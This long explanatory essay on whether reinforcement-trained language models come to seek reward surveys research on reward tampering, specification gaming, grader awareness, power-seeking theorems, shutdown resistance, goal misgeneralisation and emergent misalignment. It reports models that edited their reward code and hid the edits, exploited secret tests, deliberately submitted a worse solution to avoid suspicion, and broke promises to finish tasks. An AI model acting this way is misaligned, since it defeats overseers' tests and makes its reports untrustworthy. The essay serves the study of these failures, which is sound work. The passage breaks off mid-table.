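Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Steve Byrnes, another commenter, thought this depended on what happens early in training, when reward and task completion still go together and the agent may come to value either one. He suggested that an agent that values completing the task and understands its situation may then avoid experiments that would change its values, such as pressing the button.

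Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Byrnes's account is harder to believe for RLHF. The account seems plausible if reward and task diverge only in extreme cases, such as an AI seizing control of the reward. With human feedback, however, they differ slightly everywhere, and a model can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which answer will be rated highest.

Suppose that on one prompt in fifty the reward model gives a flattering answer one point more than a correct one. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty does little to stop a model from exploiting this gap. But a narrow habit of flattery on that kind of prompt earns the same extra point as a general policy of pleasing the grader. On the other 49 prompts, the grader-pleasing policy and an honest one give the same answers, so training favours neither. Byrnes added that regularisation could favour a policy even if another earned slightly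 more reward. Finnveden's argument is a good reason to expect RLHF to produce answers that raters like, but it doesn't establish that the model will think about raters.

### A learning algorithm inside the network

The pseudonymous essayist gwern raised a different objection, that a simple training algorithm can produce a system much more sophisticated than itself. In gwern's example, a network chooses between two slot machines, and only the left one pays well. A small network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to choose left every time. Turner's description fits this network, which keeps choosing left after the machines swap places and can change only with more training.

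The same algorithm can also train a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next, and the trainer can feed it the rewards it has received so far. If the machines sometimes swap during training, the network learns to detect the swaps. When they swap after training, it fails a few times and then changes machines, even though its weights are frozen.

We can calculate what such a network should learn. Suppose the good machine pays 80% of the time, the bad one pays 20% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. A failure on the machine that used to be good is four times as likely after a swap. Four failures in a row therefore raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 256:99, a probability of about 72%, and the network should change machines. REINFORCE doesn't do this calculation, but training with it favors networks that approximate it. gwern compares this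 to how evolution produced people who can plan without doing any planning itself.

From this, gwern concluded that Turner's argument applies to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. Language models learn in pretraining to imitate people who plan, and gwern maintains that reward is the target for them and that this is why they cheat on tests. This is a much broader claim than the slot-machine example supports. In a more careful statement, gwern says that a model-free algorithm *may* learn something that optimises reward, and that a planning algorithm may learn something that doesn't, depending on the data, the network and the amount of training.

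The recurrent network also received its past rewards as input. In standard RLHF, the language model sees a prompt and writes an answer, but it doesn't receive a score as text. Any knowledge of what the reward model favours would have to come from its training or its general knowledge. The word "obsolete" fits Turner's picture of the untrained network better than it fits the algorithms, since PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods. Turner mostly had in mind agents that begin knowing nothing, and he said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model.

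The two also argued about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which combines a neural network with a search through future moves. gwern cited it as an exception to Turner's claim. Turner replied that the search relies on the network's learned estimates of positions, so the program may be pursuing something that correlated with reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. gwern answered that deeper search corrects the estimates until only the true reward matters. He added that programs with this kind of search give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because only the final result counts. Board games can't settle this, because under the rules a win and the reward for a win are the same event.

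### The prediction that agents will take over their reward

In 2022, the year of Turner's essay, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne predicted the opposite, that sufficiently advanced agents would intervene in how their own reward is provided. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their paper as analyzing the limiting case.

In one thought experiment, a box displays a number showing how well things are going in the world, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number in front of the camera. A capable agent has reason to find out which is true, and it can test this by holding a card with a higher number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has a reason to keep control of the camera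 and to stop people from taking the card away.

Cohen and his co-authors assume an agent that plans to maximise its future reward, and ask what it will take its reward to be. Turner doubts that training produces such a planner. Work on self-modification by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) helps connect the two positions. According to *The Veto Variable*, they concluded that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges possible futures by its current utility function, meaning its present measure of how good an outcome is. A tidying robot that values a clean room will imagine a future in which it sits pressing its reward button, see that the room is dirty, and reject the plan. A robot that judges each future by the reward it would then receive will press the button. Both forecasts can therefore be correct about the agents they describe, but we still need to find out which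 kind a given training method produces.

### Gaming the task and seeking the reward

By 2025 language models were cheating on coding tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. In a later essay he answered that people had been using the term "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. *Specification gaming* means scoring well by an unintended solution, such as writing the expected outputs of the tests into a program instead of solving the problem. *Reward-seeking*, the subject of his 2022 essay, means acting to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner calls this reward optimisation. A model might seek reward by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number, or by searching for whatever text its reward model scores highest. The boat that circled in the lagoon gamed its specification, and Turner thinks nearly all the cheating observed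 in language models is of the same kind.

He stands by three claims: reward is not by definition an agent's target, reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings, and systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimise the reward signal. The first two are about how to understand reward, so no amount of cheating could refute them. The third is a forecast, and he has become less sure of it.

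In 2022 Turner reasoned that an agent would acquire other aims before it knew that reward existed. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can produce thoughts about reward from the first update, and training can then reinforce them. Turner now considers this a mistake in his argument. He adds that pretraining may teach a model the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, which it could then act out. He also thinks it would probably be easy to make a language model put reward first on purpose, for instance by telling it to.

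He still predicts that reward-seeking won't arise spontaneously. He would consider himself wrong if researchers published a credible demonstration of a system that chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The system would have to try to influence the signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that tell the model to maximise reward. His second prediction, about the cause of such behaviour, fails if the result also appears in a model trained on text that doesn't discuss AI, if it persists after researchers remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or if a credible analysis traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

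Some readers doubted that the distinction matters in practice, because a model in use normally has no reward signal to overwrite and a model that games its task does harm whatever its motive. Another reader replied that developers who expected a true reward-seeker would put more effort into protecting the reward calculation. The boundary is also sometimes unclear. One commenter brought up a model that had to make a function run quickly and rewrote the timer to return zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the reward calculation, but an unintended solution to the task if the timer is only an input to that calculation, like the camera in the example from Cohen and his co-authors.

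### How often a model rewrote its reward

In the main experiment on tampering, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

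Turner writes that the model edited the reward in only 8 of 33,000 trials (0.02%) and takes this as support for his third claim. Anthropic reported 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%). In seven of the 45, the model also altered the tests that might have revealed the edit, and Turner's figure is close to this smaller count. A version trained only to be helpful never edited the reward in 100,000 trials.

Both rates are far below Turner's threshold of 70%, even though the training had encouraged gaming. But a model that had only practised milder kinds of gaming sometimes went on to edit its reward, which the helpful version never did. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) notes that the actual training didn't use the edited files. The model therefore never learned from a successful edit, and the experiment can't show how quickly tampering would spread if it increased the reward. The experiment also doesn't test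 ordinary RLHF, because the researchers deliberately rewarded gaming.

### What cheating and stated reasons leave open

Specification gaming, which a system can do without any concept of reward, is much more common. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles from 2017 for studying safety in classical agents. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe performance. Direct optimisation reliably raised the visible reward, but safe performance did not improve and sometimes got worse.

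Some recent cases look more like an interest in the grader. Højmark and colleagues describe a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. Some intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often searched for and read the program that graded them. A model may study its grader because it cares about the score, or because knowing the grader helps it finish its task.

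Models also write about their graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI call reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task "metagaming". They found that it increased during part of o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, in games and ordinary capability tests as well as alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

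Such statements are still ambiguous. Turner lists four things a model might mean when it writes that an action will bring higher reward. It might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating a phrase that AIs use in its training text, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself. The scoring in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) makes part of this distinction. A judge model reads the private reasoning of an assistant whose user claims to be one of its graders, and records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it mentions suspicion of a test.

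A model can also take its grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic weakened an internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This intervention is better evidence than a written remark because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. It doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval or uses information about the grader for another purpose.

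Even if an AI tampered with its reward, that would not prove it was seeking reward. Quintin Pope observed in a note to Turner's essay that an AI might seize its reward button to prevent anyone from changing its values, which Pope called power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. From the outside, this might look the same as a robot putting a card in front of its camera to get reward.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

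Højmark and colleagues show why it is unreliable to test for reward-seeking by telling a model that the user wants one thing and the grader another, then watching which it does. In their examples, one model recognised the grader's stated preference as a trap, and another did what the user wanted because it expected graders to reward that.

They therefore changed what models believed through fine-tuning instead of the prompt. They trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, meeting transcripts and style guides, describing a world where the grader and another party had opposite preferences. The documents described what each party liked but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

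Suppose the preference is about list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, as against explicit loops. One copy of the model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader likes them, users don't}) - R(\text{users like them, grader doesn't})$$

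A model scores above zero if it follows the grader, below zero if it follows users, and about zero if it ignores both. The test needs two opposed parties because in early trials, when the documents mentioned only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that wrote comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader rose during training relative to each of three rivals: users, OpenAI's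 leadership and a fictional EU law. The measure changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these rivals against each other, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish the job without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

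| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time. Documents in which OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty but the grader rewarded finishing barely changed that rate. Documents in which the grader insisted on honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

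Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why these models also changed their coding style.

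This is the best evidence so far against the view that models only game specifications, because the behaviour followed from a belief about the grader. It doesn't refute Turner's forecast. None of the models tried to influence the reward signal. The promise test comes close to meeting one of his conditions, because the late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though this meant leaving the job unfinished. But the documents may also have drawn its attention to honesty in general, and Turner asks for the same choice across varied tasks. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does, to include any model whose beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means, such as to avoid being modified.

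The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming problems. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

### What would test RLHF

The o3 checkpoints and Redwood's models learned from automatic graders, so these findings concern RLVR. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an RLHF-trained chat model might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, but they did not test this. They cite Marks and colleagues (2025), who taught a model what reward models supposedly score highly and found that it then behaved accordingly. Marks and colleagues built that model to have a hidden objective, so their result shows that a model can pursue high scores from a reward model, but not that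 RLHF makes it do so.

The same method would work for RLHF with documents stating that the reward model prefers bulleted lists and users prefer paragraphs, or the reverse. Researchers could apply these documents to copies of one model from before, during and after RLHF. If later copies increasingly followed the reward model's stated preference over the users', that would show that RLHF itself increases sensitivity to the grader. Running RLVR from the same starting model would show which method increases it more.

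Two additions would bring the experiment closer to Turner's question. Some tasks should offer a high score for work left undone and no score for work completed, without involving promises or other questions of honesty. The model's beliefs should again come from documents rather than the prompt, and additional documents should state that developers record certain scores but never use them for training. A model that values the score itself would still pursue those scores, while one that seeks approval only to avoid modification would have no reason to. Running the experiment on a model whose pretraining text contained no discussion of AI would show whether reward-seeking depends on having read about it.

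## Whether findings about classical agents predict how RLHF models behave

A model that does not pursue reward could still resemble a classical agent in worrying ways. It might resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal, or it might pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. Researchers have shown the first tendency in classical agents by proof and the second by experiment. To know whether either result applies to an RLHF-trained model, we have to check whether the conditions behind that result hold for the model.

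### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined the old claim that intelligent agents will gather resources and avoid shutdown whatever their final goal. They proved that in many MDPs, the best policy for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open. Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that reward is not a trained system's target.

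Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path leads to an off switch and the other to a hall with three rooms, and the robot stays permanently at the switch or in whichever room it chooses. Its score is its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the off switch and the three rooms. The off switch has the highest reward in 6 of these, so the best policy avoids it in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases. With 99 rooms, the best policy would avoid the switch in 99% of cases.

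Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which Turner and colleagues define as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy for reward function $R$, and the formula averages this value over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step. If each resting place has a random reward between 0 and 1, the robot's power at the off switch is 1/2, because it can only get the reward there. In the hall its power is 3/4, the average of the best of three random rewards.

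In the theorem, "most" refers to a count over the ways of reassigning a reward function's values among the states. Turner and colleagues show that, for any reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour the side with more options as favour the other side. The count covers possible reward functions and isn't weighted by how likely anyone is to use them.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an exactly optimal policy. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. The result about shutdown also requires an agent that gives weight to rewards in the distant future. With a discount factor of γ = 0, an agent choosing between two paths compares only the next state on each, and if the rewards of those states come from the same distribution, neither path has an advantage.

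Many games meet these conditions. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but expected their main conclusions to generalise. In a sequel, Turner dropped the requirement of optimality and required only that the decision process be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing the reward can redirect its choices.

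### The theorem and a chat model

If we treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, the theorem barely applies, because the model has no options left to protect after it answers.

The token-level reading does contain a kind of shutdown, because the end marker stops the episode. Suppose there are ten ordinary tokens and an answer can contain at most four. There are then 11,111 possible answers, including the empty one that results from ending at once. If every answer has a different reward, the best policy writes at least one token under 11,110 of every 11,111 ways of assigning those rewards to answers. So the theorem holds here, but it only predicts that the model won't give an empty answer.

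Most of those reward functions would also score gibberish highest. A reward model trained on human choices isn't chosen at random from them, so the count is little evidence of what that model rewards. Turner and colleagues raised this point themselves. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but added that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

The KL penalty also breaks the symmetry that the theorem depends on. For example, an operator might ask a chat model to stop working, and the model could comply or carry on in one of three ways. The reference model complies 97% of the time and carries on in each of the three ways 1% of the time. The four responses again have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

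With β = 1, the best penalised policy complies at least 76% of the time, even if complying has the lowest reward. With β = 0.1, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by about 22,000. The policy then almost always carries on in 18 of the 24 cases, the same proportion as for the robot. A strong penalty therefore makes the policy hard to retarget and makes its behaviour depend mostly on what the pretrained model tended to do.

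Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to using power-seeking theorems, including Turner's, to argue that AI may soon pose an existential risk. But a theorem that doesn't apply to a chat model can't show that the model is safe either. A particular reward model might still give high scores to resisting shutdown, and a count over all possible reward functions wouldn't reveal that.

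### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The experimental result holds under much weaker conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that had the correct reward throughout training but still learned to pursue a different goal. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

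Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents, neural networks trained with PPO, became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

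Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels.

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

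Another agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. An optimal policy would not have collected the extra keys, because they were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. The agent gathered more of a resource than it needed because of its training, and the theorem about optimal policies doesn't predict this.

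Langosco and colleagues describe two conditions as necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work in new situations, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Neither condition requires a long horizon or an optimal policy. Langosco and colleagues also point out that supervised models can fail in a similar way when they rely on misleading features.

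RLHF seems to meet both conditions. Its prompts cover many subjects, and a good answer often has other features, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user. If most users in the training prompts hold correct opinions, the reward favours agreement about as much as accuracy, and a model that learned to agree would look accurate until a user was wrong. The CoinRun result suggests that adding even a few prompts from mistaken users could help, if developers know which proxy to look for.

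In RLHF, the reward model may have learned the proxy too. If a language model flatters a mistaken user, developers can check how the reward model scores the flattery. A high score would mean the reward was wrong, as it was for the boat in the lagoon. A low score would suggest the reward was right and the language model generalised badly, as the CoinRun agent did.

Experiments with games also can't show which proxy a language model will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are easier to learn than the real goal. For a network trained from scratch on pixels, moving right was apparently easier to learn than finding a coin. A pretrained language model already has concepts of honesty, flattery and helpfulness, so different proxies may be easy for it to learn.

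### Turner's objection to carrying results over

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk [existential risk] are wrong*, argues that researchers often applied conclusions from classical reinforcement learning to language models without checking whether the same causes were present. One of his examples is the boat that drove in circles, which is poor evidence that a future AI will seize control of its reward. Training directly rewarded the boat for circling, whereas people who worry about an AI seizing control of its reward usually expect it to do so without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

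Turner applies this criticism to his own work. He writes that thinking of RL agents as reward maximisers led him to spend thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems, and he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments".

The counting argument he mainly attacks concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the subject, describes the argument this way. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score well, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do so. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

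Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who say the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns 80 of the 100 sums of two single digits, whose answers run from 0 to 18. There are about 4 × 10²⁵ ways to answer the remaining 20, and only about one in a billion gets more than half right. Counting possible functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail almost always. But trained networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen, because training strongly favours some functions over others.

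One reader asked why Turner put the power-seeking theorem in the same category as the scheming argument, since the theorem seems to describe optimisation pressure instead of a count. Both descriptions are partly right. No counting is needed to establish whether the best policy for a given reward function avoids shutdown. Counting comes in when someone uses a result about "most reward functions" to predict what will happen with the one developers use. That inference fails because developers don't choose reward functions at random, much as the scheming argument fails because training doesn't choose networks at random.

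Turner limits his conclusion to models trained with pretraining and "light RLHF". He doesn't claim that AI is safe, and he worries about people turning models into autonomous agents and giving them large projects.

### Replies to Turner

Several readers questioned whether "light RLHF" still described how developers trained models. One asked about a powerful AI trained for a very long time on tasks that reward only the outcome, until it learns to pursue outcomes in many settings. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce agency, though he didn't think it would lead to disaster by default.

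The growth of RLVR since 2024 has made that exchange more important. Turner's argument still fits a model trained like InstructGPT, but it covers much less of what developers now release.

Turner had accused Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* of confusing reinforcement learning with the creation of reward seekers. Another reader defended Bostrom, arguing that he was describing programs that learn to evaluate states and act in the world, and that RLHF is a very different procedure. On this view, Bostrom was right about the systems he had in mind, and the mistake was to apply his description to chat models, which supports Turner's warning about language models. The reader also pointed out that some newer agents do plan with a learned model of their environment, so the older arguments may become relevant again.

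A related reply distinguished a policy *optimised for* reward, which has been through a process that tends to increase reward, from one that is *optimal for* reward, which gets as much reward as possible. People often confuse the two phrases. The power-seeking theorem concerns optimal policies, while real training produces optimised ones. Knowing the optimum can still be useful if there is reason to think that training gets close to it.

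Defenders of the counting argument also replied that they had meant to count settings of a network's parameters, not the functions those settings produce. Counting settings would be better, since training may find a function more easily if many settings produce it. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to do this count.

Perhaps the most effective reply was that refuting the counting argument changes little for people who never relied on it. One reader worried about scheming mainly because it intuitively seemed useful for many different goals. Another agreed that light RLHF probably wouldn't produce a schemer but put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%. Justifying a very low estimate would take evidence about what training does produce, not just the refutation of one argument for scheming.

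### A character learned in pretraining

Pretraining offers another explanation of why a chat model might behave like a power-seeking agent. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many *personas* based on the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus, author of the 2022 essay *Simulators*. In a shorter account, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the Assistant starts out as pure role-play, and later training doesn't change that basic picture.

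This resembles the view of RLHF as conditioning a predictor, but it gives more specific predictions about generalisation. Training the Assistant on an answer should make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer, in other situations too.

Marks and colleagues use the persona account to explain *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Afterwards it also expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, which have little to do with code. On the persona account, the change spreads because someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs may well be malicious in other ways. The broader change disappears if the training requests openly ask for insecure code, because a character who writes it on request is only following instructions.

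In Langosco and colleagues' terms, the malicious character is a proxy that fits the training data and carries over to new situations. The persona account can therefore be seen as a theory of which proxies a pretrained model learns easily. It is compatible with goal misgeneralisation, but it suggests looking for the proxies in human writing rather than in experiments with games.

Other experiments show that training a model on facts about its character can change its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When asked to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

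A model's apparent ambitions may also come from fiction. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. Claude continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a familiar example from writing about AI takeovers. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. Because the remark already assumed that Claude had a secret goal, the test shows where Claude found its answer but doesn't show that it wants to make paperclips. A chat model's talk of seizing power may likewise come from fiction, so it is weak evidence that the power-seeking theorem applies to the model.

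Researchers have also found features inside the networks that become active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Artificially strengthening one of these features makes the Assistant behave the same way. This shows that the Assistant's behaviour depends partly on concepts the model also uses for other characters.

The main experiments on generalisation trained models on example answers or documents, not with RLHF or RLVR. They show that a small amount of training can change a model's character, but they don't show how much reinforcement learning adds to that character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They consider the possibility that the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve those aims.

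They also say that behaviour very unlike any human or fictional character would count against their model. Karpathy's example of a model that answers "the the the the" seems to be such a case, since hardly any character talks that way, and a flawed reward easily explains it. The persona account may therefore work best when the KL penalty is strong, and less well after long training on a flawed reward.

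### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose an RLHF-trained model objects when someone wants to shut it down. It may have learned from reward to keep useful options open, or it may be imitating the many fictional AIs that fear shutdown. An experiment could vary the wording of the choice separately from its consequences. The option to stop would be called "shutdown" in some versions and have a neutral name, such as "option B", in others. Under each name, stopping would make the model's task impossible in some versions and have no effect on the task in others.

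| Name of the choice | Effect of stopping | If the model protects useful options | If it plays an AI that fears shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Task becomes impossible | Resists | Resists |
| Shutdown | No effect on the task | Accepts | Resists |
| Option B | Task becomes impossible | Resists | Accepts |
| Option B | No effect on the task | Accepts | Accepts |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations, but a sensible human character would also protect an unfinished task, so researchers would need to repeat the test on copies of the model from before, during and after RLHF. If the effect of the consequences grew during training and the effect of the word "shutdown" did not, this would suggest that RLHF had taught the model to protect its options. Using several reward models would show whether the change depended on what they rewarded.

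Researchers could also change the characters and keep the reward the same. They would continue pretraining one copy of a model on stories about AIs that accept shutdown, and another copy on stories about AIs that resist it. Both would then go through the same RLHF, with prompts that never mention shutdown. If the two still reacted differently to shutdown, the difference must have come from the stories. If both came to resist it equally, RLHF would be the more likely cause. Each copy should keep its own reference model for the KL penalty, since a shared one would push both towards the same behavior.

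The insecure-code experiment needs another control. When the training request openly asks for bad code, the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees that request, without changing its idea of the Assistant. Researchers could instead add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the training requests. If this also prevented the broader misalignment, the effect would probably come from the presence of a cue in the prompt. If only a sentence that excused the bad code prevented it, the persona account would have much better support. Repeating the comparison with a reward model that favours insecure code would show whether the same explanation holds under RLHF.

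## What changes when the model acts over many steps

In standard RLHF, the episode ends when the model finishes its answer. Many current models also search the web, run programs and edit files, and the result of each action affects what they should do next.

Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program that calculates delivery dates and prices. The fault is equally likely to be in the dates file or the prices file. The model can run a test, which prints an error message, and it has time to edit only one file. If it edits the right file, the program works and the model gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets 0.

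A model that edits a file immediately picks the right one half the time. If it first runs the test and then edits the file named in the error message, it succeeds 90% of the time, assuming the message identifies the right file that often. Running the test earns no reward by itself and helps only because the model can use the result to choose which file to edit. A fixed plan such as "run the test, then edit the dates file" still succeeds only half the time, so we can no longer treat the whole sequence of actions as one arm of a bandit.

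This situation is called a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the state. The environment can still be deterministic. Here, the fault was in one file before the model started, and running the test twice would print the same message. The model is uncertain only because it hasn't looked yet, like a robot in a room it can't fully see.

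Early actions also change what the model can do later. If the model edits the wrong file, it may introduce a second bug. If it deletes the failing test, it can no longer check whether a repair worked.

The error message appears in the context alongside the model's own words, but the training update should treat it differently. The test program wrote the message, so its probability drops out of the policy gradient, as the rule for the robot's floor did. The uninterrupted text the model writes between two outside messages can still count as a single action, so the bandit interpretation applies within one such stretch but not across several.

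### One step against many

In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) survey more than five hundred works and formally contrast what they call preference-based reinforcement fine-tuning with *agentic* reinforcement learning, in which the model acts repeatedly in an environment.

| | Preference-based tuning | Agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| State | One prompt | A changing world, which the model partly observes |
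| Action | Text | Text, or a command to a tool or environment |
| Next state | The end, with certainty | Drawn from $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ |
| Reward | One score, $r(a)$ | A reward for completing the task, sometimes with smaller ones for progress |
| Objective | $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\big]$ |

The left column describes RLHF as a one-step problem and omits its KL penalty. The right column is close to the textbook description of a classical agent. The algorithms are largely the same, since Zhang and colleagues list REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO for both.

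Their "preference-based" column also includes rewards from an automatic check, with DeepSeek R1 as the example. The dividing line therefore runs between one step and many, and the source of the reward is a separate matter:

| | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from people's preferences | InstructGPT | The simulated robots and Atari players of 2017 |
| Reward from an automatic check | A model solving a mathematics problem | A coding agent whose program must pass tests |

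Human feedback doesn't confine a method to one step, because it began with agents that acted over many.

The survey's scheme fits tool use better than conversation. Zhang and colleagues say that text actions leave the environment unchanged and that only structured actions, such as tool calls, can alter it. But a chat model's reply influences what the user writes next, and Zhang and colleagues count user messages among the signals that an agent accumulates. If training covers a whole conversation, a text reply can change the state as much as a tool call does.

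### Which step deserves the credit

Suppose the model currently runs the test in half its episodes, so it repairs the program 70% of the time overall. A simple policy gradient gives every action in an episode the same credit, the result minus the 0.7 average, just as it does for the tokens of a single answer. Training with accurate value estimates instead credits each action with the resulting change in expected success. Expected success rises from 0.7 to 0.9 once the model has run the test and read the message, then goes to 1 or 0 after the edit.

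| Result of testing, then editing | Credit to each action, simple method | Credit to the test, with value estimates | Credit to the edit, with value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
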